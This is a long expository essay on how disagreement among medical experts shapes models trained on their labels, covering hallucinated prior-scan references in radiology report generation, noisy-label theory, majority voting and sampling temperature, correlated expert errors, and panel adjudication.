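Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* describes a study of 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration, where radiologists received cases nearly at random at each location and time. Within one location and time, the chance that a particular radiologist reads a film therefore hardly depends on the film. That chance could still vary between hospitals, and a model that recognises a hospital from the look of its films could learn the habits of that hospital's radiologists.

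Other departments send hard cases to specialists. Suppose specialists report pneumonia on 30% of a difficult type of film and general radiologists report it on 70%. If specialists read 90% of these films, the model learns a pneumonia probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. Random assignment to equal numbers of specialists and generalists would have given 0.5. On routine films, the model would learn mainly from generalists, who read most of them. Specialists' reports therefore get more weight where their skill matters most, without anyone having to label the cases as hard.

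Abreu and colleagues tested this effect with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. Each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, a small language model trained on their text answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy dropped when they wrote more often about subjects they didn't know. For two experts, the paper proves that the model can outperform both only if being the better expert on a case correlates with being the one more likely to answer it.

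These simulated questions had right answers, but when experts legitimately disagree, there may be no better expert to favour. If specialists and generalists differ only in their thresholds, the model will apply the specialists' threshold to films that look difficult and the generalists' to films that look routine. Two patients with similar shadows could get different reports because one film resembles those that specialists usually read.

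Routing can also mislead the model when it depends on information outside the image. Suppose an emergency department sends films to a specialist only if a blood test already suggests infection. The specialist will report more pneumonia than colleagues, partly because the specialist's patients are sicker. The model receives neither the blood test nor the reader's name, so it cannot separate the specialist's judgment from how the patients were selected.

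### Whole reports

Radiology reports are long, and a language model writes them one token at a time. Its training loss is the cross-entropy for each token, given the image and the text so far. The mixture formula still applies, but each token also gives evidence about which expert's style the text follows.

Suppose two radiologists read equal numbers of films, and a model is trained on their reports. One radiologist begins 90% of reports with a sentence about the heart, and the other begins 10% that way. A report sampled from the model is at first equally likely to follow either radiologist. If it begins with the heart, the probability that it is following the first radiologist rises to 0.9. If it then shows a second, unrelated habit with the same frequencies, the probability rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99. The rest of the report will then usually follow that radiologist's habits.

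Sampling therefore tends to reproduce one expert's style, provided the model has learned which habits go together. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023), a paper on learning from demonstrations, describes sampling from a mixture as choosing one component and then acting according to it. The same applies to opinions. If about 60% of experts would report pneumonia on a disputed film, a model that had learned the expert distribution would report it in about 60% of its samples, so two reports on the same film could reach opposite conclusions.

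Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, avoids this variation but tends to produce stock phrases. Thousands of reports can describe a normal lung in the same few words. An abnormality varies in place, size and certainty, and radiologists can describe each of these in many ways, so the probability of mentioning it is divided among many texts.

With greedy decoding, the model's finding can depend on how the radiologists' sentences begin, even when their opinions stay the same. In the earlier example, six radiologists report pneumonia in three different phrasings, each with a share of 0.2, and four use the same sentence for a clear film. If the clear-film sentence begins with "Lungs" and the others begin with "Patchy", "Hazy" and "Faint", greedy decoding picks "Lungs" at 0.4 and then calls the film clear. If all three pneumonia phrasings began with "There", that word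 would have a probability of 0.6, and the report would mention pneumonia.

### References that use information the model lacks

Radiologists often compare a film with earlier scans of the same patient. If a model receives only the current film, its references depend on information that it cannot see. Writing z for that information, the model fits:

p(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of film have had earlier scans, which their radiologists always mention. The model minimizes its loss by mentioning an earlier scan with probability 0.7, even for patients who have never had one. These false mentions result from fitting the references accurately, so more training on the same references would not remove them.

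In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found that 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR contained at least one of 18 keywords associated with earlier scans, such as "unchanged" or "prior". This is an upper estimate of how many reports use those keywords to refer to earlier scans, because "change" can also describe a finding on the current film. Three existing systems had learned to make such references without having seen an earlier film. In the paper's examples, one called the outline of the heart "stable", another called the contours of the central chest "unchanged", and the third wrote that an enlargement of the heart "may have progressed".

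As a remedy, the paper removed the comparisons from the training reports and retrained one of the systems. The system's best score for similarity to radiologists' reports rose from 0.229 to 0.235. A radiologist and two medical students had also removed the comparisons from the test reports, so part of this small gain may reflect a closer match in style. *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) measured invented comparisons directly and found them in 43.0% of its model's reports. Deleting the sentences with comparisons from the training data reduced these inventions by 99.8%. A score for the accuracy of the clinical findings fell by 4.0%, perhaps because some of the deleted sentences also described the current film.

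Later researchers looked for more selective methods. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to mark whether all, part or none of each line of a report referred to an earlier exam. Where only part of a line did, GPT-4 rewrote it to remove the reference and keep the rest. The paper then used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one version of a text over another.

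Deleting every comparison from the training reports also leaves a model unable to make valid ones when a hospital does supply earlier scans, as *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises. The paper's alternative shifts the model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights, so a hospital can switch the correction off when earlier scans are available. On MIMIC-CXR, this modestly reduced sentences with invented comparisons in one model, from 0.22 to 0.16 per report, but had no effect on another, LLaVA-Med.

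The most direct solution is to give the model the information the radiologist had. Kang and colleagues trained one version of MedGemma-4B on single images, and another with earlier studies, other views and the reason for the scan where available. They then tested both without this context and searched the generated reports for words such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". The version trained on single images used these words in 43.8% of impressions and 22.9% of findings sections, which describe what the image shows. The version trained with context used them in 25.8% and 10.7%.

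Training with context taught the model to make fewer comparisons when it had nothing to compare, but a quarter of impressions still contained one of the words. Some of these would be harmless, since "developing" can describe a current film. Others probably remain because the training data didn't include every scan the radiologists had consulted. When a radiologist compares the film with a scan from another hospital, for example, the model still learns from the report to write about a scan it hasn't seen.

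Newer systems can take earlier studies and clinical context as input along with the images. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts reports this way. Hospitals won't always have all of these inputs, though, and some recent models still invent details when they receive only an image.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, gave five models a single frontal film from each of 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists, who did not know the source of each report, looked for information that could not have come from that film, such as a comparison, a patient history or a reference to a side view. They found it in 0.3% of assessments for the best model and between 5.4% and 17.4% for the other four. MAIRA-2 had the highest rate, although Kang and colleagues list it as designed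 to use clinical context.

The radiologists' own reports had a rate of 0.1%, but Lim and colleagues had excluded patients whose reports contained comparisons, which kept that figure low. The best model, AIRead, comes from Soombit.ai, a company both senior authors are affiliated with. Its result suggests that a model can write a report from a single film with very few inventions, but the comparison doesn't show whether the training data, the training method or something else made the difference.

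## The view that disagreement is noise the model averages away

If radiologists split 60:40 in favor of pneumonia on the disputed films, a model that fits its labels well gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6 on those films. People who regard disagreement as noise want the model to learn each patient's condition instead. They see a radiologist's report as a reading from an unreliable thermometer, and they think the 60:40 split reflects radiologists' errors rather than the patients' conditions.

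There is a good case for this view. Whether a treatment works depends on what the patient has, and much expert disagreement looks like measurement error. The breast pathologists, for example, contradicted their own earlier readings of atypia cases almost as often as they contradicted each other.

Errors of this kind also cancel. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on a language model's repeated attempts at competition mathematics, bases majority voting on Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. Five such radiologists, each right 70% of the time, would reach a correct majority on 84% of films, and fifteen would on 95%. A model trained on one reading per film can get much the same benefit because it pools the readings of similar films.

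### Errors equally common in both directions

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out when a learner can recover the truth from unreliable labels. Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. The official's training examples come from luggage searches, which sometimes overlook contraband or wrongly flag an innocent traveller. Angluin and Laird assume that each label is wrong independently with the same probability η, which is below one half. The official then only needs to go through a list of candidate rules and pick the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

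To see why this works, take a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more, as long as η is below one half, but the margin can be small. With 40% of labels wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases disagrees with 42%. The number of examples in their bound grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is 16 times as large when 40% of labels are wrong as when 10% are.

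The same algebra applies when the film leaves the diagnosis uncertain. If t is the true probability of disease given the film, the share of positive labels is:

observed = t(1 − η) + (1 − t)η = 0.5 + (1 − 2η)(t − 0.5)

The observed probability of an answer is above one half exactly when its true probability is, so a classifier that picks the more probable answer makes the same choice whether it is trained on noisy or clean labels. However, its predicted probabilities are too close to one half. When 30% of the labels are wrong, a true probability of 0.9 appears as 0.66.

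Real networks tolerate much less noise than the theorem allows. In *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images*, classifiers trained on pathology slides with deliberately added wrong labels tolerated up to 10% mislabelled slides in a two-class task and up to 20% in tasks on lung and colon cancer. The theorem's limit of one half applies when the learner can have as many examples as it needs, but a network trained on a limited archive can start memorising wrong labels at much lower noise rates.

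### When misses outnumber false alarms

Experts seldom miss a disease exactly as often as they report it wrongly, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes unequal errors as the more common pattern in cancer data. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, extended the theory to this case. Let a be the miss rate, the probability that a patient with the disease gets a negative label, and b the false-alarm rate, the probability that a patient without it gets a positive one. Positive labels come from diseased patients whom the expert caught and healthy patients whom the expert overcalled:

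observed = (1 − a)t + b(1 − t) = (1 − a − b)t + b

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.05, this becomes 0.55t + 0.05. The table compares it with errors of 30% in both directions.

| True probability of disease | Observed, 30% errors both ways | Observed, 40% misses and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

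A model that diagnoses disease when the observed probability reaches 0.5 now has the wrong threshold. Solving 0.55t + 0.05 = 0.5 gives t = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82, so a patient with a 75% chance of disease would get a negative result. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the model already reproduces the labels correctly.

If the developer knows a and b, the correction is easy. A true probability of 0.5 appears as (1 − a + b)/2 = 0.325, so the developer can lower the cutoff to that value. Natarajan and colleagues build the same correction into training by weighting mistakes on positive labels by 0.675 and mistakes on negative labels by 0.325.

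Their other method changes the loss. For each positive label, the new loss is 1.73 times the loss for "disease" minus 0.73 times the loss for "no disease". For each negative label, it is 1.09 times the loss for "no disease" minus 0.09 times the loss for "disease". Averaged over the expert's errors, the new loss equals the original loss on the true label. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, both methods were more than 88% accurate.

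The conclusion depends heavily on the rates of misses and false alarms. At 40% misses and 5% false alarms, for example, no film could get more than 60% positive reports, so a 60:40 split would mean that every one of these patients has pneumonia. Natarajan and colleagues treat the two rates as known in the theory and tune them in the experiments. A hospital could measure them where biopsies or later scans settle the diagnosis, or estimate each expert's rates from films that several experts have read.

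### How a model can outperform its teachers

If experts' errors cancel, a model trained on their answers might become better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues call this transcendence and prove that imitation alone cannot produce it when each case goes to a randomly chosen expert. A model that fits such data perfectly gives each answer with the experts' average probability, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's. If three radiologists are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of films, a model that samples its reports from the learned distribution is right on 70%.

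The result changes if the developer lowers the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its more probable answers. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.69 at τ = 0.5 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, it reaches 1 and the model always gives the experts' most common answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts even if no two of them saw the same case.

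The most common answer among several experts can be far more accurate than any one expert. Suppose four specialists each know a different quarter of a field and guess at random among four possible answers elsewhere. Each is right 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 44% of the time. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and three guess. Over many guesses, the four together give the right answer about 44% of the time and each wrong answer about 19%, so the most common answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which relies on the non-specialists guessing at random. If all three held the same false belief, the wrong answer would win with 75%.

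They tested the idea by training small language models to continue written records of chess games, drawn from a database of about a billion games on the website Lichess. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were not given the board or the players' ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of around 1500. At the ordinary temperature of 1, these models did not outperform the players they were trained on.

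Most of the improvement came from a few positions. On average, the low temperature raised the engine's estimate of the probability of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain exceeded five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players blunder in different ways at critical moments and that the vote removes those blunders. A low temperature might also suppress the model's own mistakes, such as illegal moves, and the ratings do not separate the two effects.

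The model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they did find that moves in common positions varied less in its training games. But the two models trained on weaker players also stopped at about 1500, so that may be the limit for a small model that isn't given the board position.

Abreu and colleagues directly controlled the errors their simulated experts made about fictional people and places. In one experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held randomly generated false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its top answer, but stayed near 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Only about a fifth of the experts knew the right answer to each question, but it was still usually the most common answer because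 the wrong ones were scattered.

A model can also combine facts from different experts when no single expert knows them all, which voting cannot do. When a question required one fact from each of two experts, Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names occur together. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

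### Errors that experts share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one expert to the next. If most radiologists read a certain shadow as infection when it usually isn't, training on more of their readings makes the model more confident in the wrong answer.

Angluin and Laird give a small example of this problem. Suppose all patients in a group have the disease. Experts miss it 60% of the time on 10% of the films, and 48% of the time on the other 90%. The overall error rate is 49.2%, below one half. Yet the correct rule, "everyone has the disease", disagrees with more labels (49.2%) than a rule that calls the harder films clear (47.2%). The learner picks the wrong rule because its choice depends on whether most experts are right on each type of case.

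Correlated errors also reduce the value of additional voters. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, N voters are worth:

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* calculates that when the correlation between votes (ρ) is 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of votes is equivalent to more than 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel of voters with shared influences grows, the error rate of its majority vote approaches the share of cases in which those influences leave each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

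Language models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares fifteen of them on multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although weak models probably also contributed to that gap.

Skin cancer diagnosis allows a test with human experts, because a biopsy can check their opinions. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) used 804 images of biopsied lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each image, and the majority was right on only 65.5% of the images. If 21 dermatologists had erred independently and each had been right 60% of the time, the majority would have been right on about 83%. It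 is more likely that many of the dermatologists misjudged the same lesions than that individual accuracy on these lesions was barely above chance.

The researchers then trained one network on the majority votes and another on the biopsy results.

| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists' votes | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

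The network trained on votes was about as accurate against biopsy as the votes themselves, which were right on 65.1% of the test images. It had learned the dermatologists' errors along with their skill. Someone who tested it only against more dermatologists' votes would have measured 75% and seen no problem. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary practice, since doctors biopsy the lesions they find suspicious and the dataset was small. A biopsy result is also a pathologist's opinion, though usually a more reliable one.

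Changing the training method can help with some biased labels. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, took 1,000 chest films of children, half with pneumonia, and changed some labels to imitate careless or biased readers. In the most extreme versions, they labelled half the pneumonia films "normal" or half the normal films "pneumonia". They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random pneumonia film above a random normal one. An ordinary network scored between 65% and 79%. A second network, trained with an added penalty for making different predictions on two flipped copies of the same film, scored between 75% and 84%.

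The experiment provides little evidence about shared bias, because Hibi and colleagues picked the films to mislabel at random within each group. Their biased readers therefore had unequal miss and false-alarm rates, but within each group their errors didn't depend on how a film looked. In theory, such errors leave the ranking of films intact, since the observed probability still rises with the true one. The lower AUC came mainly from overfitting, which the penalty reduced. AUC also doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it would not reveal the shift from 0.5 to 0.82. Hibi and colleagues think a bias shared by all readers is nearly impossible to correct from the labels.

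Advocates of the noise view can reply that no other method does much better with the same labels. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) study errors that may depend on the case in any way. They measure how much of the true signal survives in the labels. With two possible answers, this is (observed probability − 0.5) / (true probability − 0.5), or zero if the labels favour the wrong answer. If the true probability is 0.9 but the labels show 0.6, the signal is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A weaker signal increases the part of the error that comes from limited data. In this example, that part is four times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about sixteen times as many labels.

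Where the signal is zero, more data does not help. If such cases make up a share ε of the total, any method that sees only the noisy labels will have an extra error of at least ε/2 on some problems with two possible answers. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise has an extra error of at most about ε. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Zhu and colleagues also obtained the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs with human labelling errors, by fitting a simple classifier to features that a network had learned without labels. These error bounds describe the worst case across many possible problems, so a developer who knows something about the errors, such as a and b, can still do better.

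### Sharpening the pneumonia films

Suppose all 1,000 patients with disputed films have pneumonia. A model that samples from the learned distribution is right on about 600 of them, and a model that always gives its top answer is right on all 1,000. If none has pneumonia, the sampling model is right on about 400 and the top-answer model on none.

Taking a majority vote over many samples from the model has the same effect. With 101 samples per film, "pneumonia" wins about 98% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) includes a proof that, as the number of samples grows, the chance that the correct answer beats a given wrong one approaches 1 if the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, and 0 if it assigns it a lower one. More samples therefore only identify the model's most probable answer more reliably.

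It could also be that only some of the patients have pneumonia. If 30% have it and nothing in the films distinguishes them from the rest, the sharpened model is right on 30% of films and the sampling model is right on 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%.

### When nobody can check the answer

A developer who sharpens the model without outcomes to check it against is assuming that most experts are right on each type of case. The labels cannot confirm this. Many combinations of error rates and disease would produce the same 600 positive reports:

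| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Share of patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 25% | 0% | 80% |
| 40% | 5% | 100% |

The view also assumes that a single true answer exists. That is reasonable for pneumonia, which a patient either has or doesn't have, even if no test settles it. It is harder to defend for the slides on which expert breast pathologists split seven to six over atypia. They may disagree about where the category begins, and a more accurate instrument couldn't resolve that.

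Angluin and Laird show how to estimate the error rate from the labels alone, by finding the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with them. On the disputed films, the best rule is to call every film pneumonia, which disagrees with 400 of the 1,000 reports, so the estimated error rate is 40%. But the method assumes that some rule is right about every case. It would give the same 40% if both reports were defensible and no radiologist had made an error.

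## The view that disagreement should be settled before training

If developers can't tell from the labels how often experts are wrong, they can look for better labels. On this view, they should send each disputed film to a panel of radiologists, or hold it until a test settles the diagnosis, and train the model only on the result.

The case is strongest when reports routinely leave a finding out, because averaging more reports can't restore it. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, compared radiologists' fresh readings of 2,160 studies in MIMIC-CXR with labels that software had extracted from the original reports. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 studies, and the extracted labels recorded it in 14. Only 55 of the 1,066 missing cases came from a report that denied the enlargement. In the rest the report didn't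 mention it, perhaps because a stable, enlarged heart had little to do with why the patient was in hospital. (Sharma and colleagues' readers usually confirmed the enlarged hearts in the original reports, but that comparison can't reveal what the reports omit.)

### How a panel settles a case

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three ways to settle disagreement: a majority vote of independent experts, a decision by a senior expert when two others differ, and discussion until everyone agrees.

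A vote among three people does little to settle cases that closely divide experts. If 60% of radiologists would report pneumonia, a random panel of three votes for it 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65). The panels would still record about 350 of the 1,000 disputed films as clear, and two panels would agree on 54% of films, compared with 52% for two single radiologists. With a 90:10 split, a panel of three gives the majority's answer 97% of the time, so small panels are good at removing occasional mistakes.

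Discussion could do better, because a reader can point to something the others overlooked. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested this on 1,100 chest films from India. Their procedure ran online, so the radiologists never had to meet:

1. Three radiologists read the film separately and mark each of six findings as present or absent. For nodules and pneumothorax, they can also hedge.
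2. If they disagree, each of them reviews the film again, in random order, and can see the others' labels and comments but not their names.
3. Each radiologist labels the film again and leaves a comment.
4. The discussion ends when all three agree, or after two rounds.
5. A majority vote decides anything still in dispute.

Most disagreements (88%) ended within two rounds. On one film, a radiologist compared the width of the heart with that of the chest and changed the minds of two colleagues who had called the heart normal.

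A second panel of three other radiologists reviewed the same films, so Duggan and colleagues could check whether its answers matched the first panel's. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Finding | Two single radiologists | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, positive if any reader says so | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
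| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (at least moderate) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Voting brought most of the improvement, and discussion added much only for fractures and edema. For fractures, counting one as present if any reader reported it worked just as well as discussion, because radiologists miss fractures but rarely report one that isn't there.

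The panels still differed on the other findings. After discussion, the second panel marked 25 to 66 more films as positive than the first for every finding except fractures. On one film, both panels discussed a possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions. A panel's unanimity is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right, and a developer who hired the other panel would have trained on different labels.

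### Adjudication in the retinopathy study

Krause and colleagues applied adjudication to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable test photographs separately, then discussed each one they differed on until they agreed.

Working alone, the specialists detected between 74% and 82% of the cases that they later agreed were moderate or worse, while their majority vote detected 88%. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, or 6%, and raised it on 97 of those. Of the 125 eyes that the specialists finally graded as mild, the majority had initially graded 58 as healthy.

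Many of the changes probably corrected plain mistakes. Krause and colleagues also compared the final grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences. In 69 cases the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and another 39 involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens, that looked like disease. Few experts would defend such a reading once a colleague pointed out the problem.

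The developers trained the model on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades. They adjudicated only 3,737 others, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to choose settings such as image resolution. The table gives the model's AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease on the test photographs.

| Reference used for scoring | Earlier model | Earlier model, sharper images | Final model |
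|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' adjudicated grade | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other changes. The final model also had more training data and a newer network design, and they didn't build a version tuned on ordinary grades for comparison. They list training on adjudicated grades as future work.

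There is better evidence that adjudication helped the researchers recognise a good design choice. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the adjudicated grades, but by less than 0.01 when measured against the vote. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less in the smaller images, so sharper images make it easier to detect. But the vote had called nearly half of the mild cases healthy, so many of these correct detections would have been scored as errors.

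### Models trained on agreed labels

The largest direct comparison of single-expert and consensus training used images of brain tissue. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* (2022), Wong, Tang and colleagues asked five neuropathologists to label images of possible amyloid deposits, the protein clumps that mark Alzheimer's disease. The labels were cored plaques, which have a dense core, diffuse plaques, and deposits in blood vessel walls, known as CAA. Each expert labelled 20,099 images in the first phase and another 10,511 about six months later. Of the images that at least one expert labelled as a cored plaque, 11% got that label from all five experts and 44% from only one.

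The researchers built consensus labels without having the experts discuss the images. They counted an image as positive if at least n of the five experts did, for each n from one to five. They then trained the same kind of network on each expert's labels and on each set of consensus labels. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, which are higher when a model finds more of the rare positives with fewer false alarms.

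| Deposit | Kappa between experts | Models trained on one expert | Models trained on consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cored plaque | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Diffuse plaque | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CAA | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Each model in the table was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the consensus models may have scored higher only because consensus labels are easier to predict. Wong and colleagues also scored every model against all five experts' labels, and the consensus models again scored higher. That comparison also favours the consensus models, because a model trained on one expert's labels is scored mostly against the other four experts.

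The second phase was fairer because it compared each single-expert model with new labels from the same expert. The model trained on the two-expert rule still did better in most cases, with an advantage of up to 0.22 for CAA. On cored plaques, where the experts' habits differed most, the single-expert models predicted their own experts' labels slightly better. Consensus training therefore seems to have removed a lot of noise, along with some real differences between experts. It also used five times as many expert readings per image, and the same effort could have gone into labeling more images.

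*GastroHUN an Endoscopy Dataset of Complete Systematic Screening Protocol for the Stomach* (Bravo, Frias and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit. Four doctors sorted photographs of the stomach by location. Networks trained on one doctor's labels had F1 scores between 82.9 and 84.8 out of 100. Networks trained only on photographs where chosen doctors agreed scored between 85.0 and 87.1, despite having fewer images. The 85.0 came from labels that at least three of the four doctors shared, the closest match to a majority vote, and was only 0.2 points above the best score from a single doctor's labels.

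Bravo and colleagues tested all these networks on photographs that all four doctors had labelled identically, so the scores exclude disputed photographs. When they tested their best agreement-trained network on every photograph, its highest kappa with any doctor was 0.70, compared with 0.79 between the two doctors who agreed most.

Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints*, also report better results with consensus labels, on MRI scans of the joints at the base of the spine. But they give no side-by-side figures, and they acknowledge that their best score came from leaving out gradings the readers disagreed on. They trained their final model on every reading and used consensus only for scoring.

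A model trained on one expert's labels can also agree more with a consensus than with that expert. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* describes a model that learned to find multiple sclerosis lesions from a single annotator. Its median F1 was 0.615 against that annotator's labels and 0.667 against an expert consensus. The model apparently did not learn some of the annotator's quirks, much as the noise view predicts. None of these experiments compared models trained on labels from before and after a discussion, so they support pooling opinions more than adjudication.

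### Who wins the discussion, and what the label leaves out

Critics worry that the most senior person will decide the answer. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist resolved differences between trainee retina specialists every week. After eight meetings, the trainees' kappa for severity was about 0.9. This agreement doesn't show whether they had learned to see more or had learned what the senior specialist preferred.

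Duggan and colleagues hid the readers' names, which removes the influence of rank from the discussion but not the pressure to join a majority. Their fracture results suggest that evidence can overcome that pressure. When one radiologist reported a fracture that two others had missed, the others generally accepted it.

A panel can't correct a mistake that all its members make, because they discuss a case only when they differ. If three readers each independently miss a faint finding 40% of the time, all three miss it in 6.4% of cases, and the film is labeled clear in the training set. That figure would be higher if the readers tended to miss the same findings. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes a riskier shortcut, in which a grade counted as correct without adjudication whenever the algorithm under test and the human grader agreed.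 Sending a random sample of unanimous cases to a new panel would at least measure how common such errors are.

The other complaint is that a settled label looks equally certain whether the experts voted ten to nil or six to four. Split votes are common. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, 52.7% of 1,018 labels depended on a majority vote among three raters. The five radiologists in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) were unanimous about collapsed lung tissue on only 232 of 500 chest films.

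Developers can reply that a clinic needs one decision and that they can store the votes beside the label. They can also leave disputed cases unsettled. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* (2026), which covers children with involuntary movements, includes stricter tests that leave cases unscored when opinion is divided. That avoids rewarding a model for matching a label on which opinion was almost evenly split, but the clinic will still have to treat those children. For those who want a model to learn the spread of opinion, the central question is whether it should train on the votes themselves.

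### When a later fact can settle the question

A biopsy, a CT scan or what later happens to the patient can provide a reference that doesn't depend on experts rereading the same image. If 30% of the patients with disputed films turn out to have pneumonia, a model trained on those outcomes learns a probability of 0.3. A model trained on the radiologists' reports learns 0.6, and one trained on a very large panel's votes learns nearly 1. The skin cancer experiment by Hekler and colleagues supports using outcomes, since the network trained on biopsy results did better than the one trained on dermatologists' votes when both were tested against biopsy results.

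But a pathologist has to read the biopsy. Pathologists nearly always agree on whether a breast sample contains invasive cancer, but they often disagree about atypia. A radiology model trained on biopsy-confirmed atypia would therefore learn from labels that reflect this disagreement, even though its developers might call them ground truth.

Outcomes are also missing for patients whom nobody followed up. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, only the 600 whose reports list pneumonia get a CT scan. The scan confirms pneumonia in 480 of them, and 200 of the other 400 also have it, so the true rate is 68%. A developer who trains only on the scanned patients gets a rate of 80%, and one who counts the unscanned patients as healthy gets 48%. Scanning a random 40 of the 400 and giving each of them ten times the weight would remove the bias on average, but it would expose people to radiation for the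 sake of the dataset.

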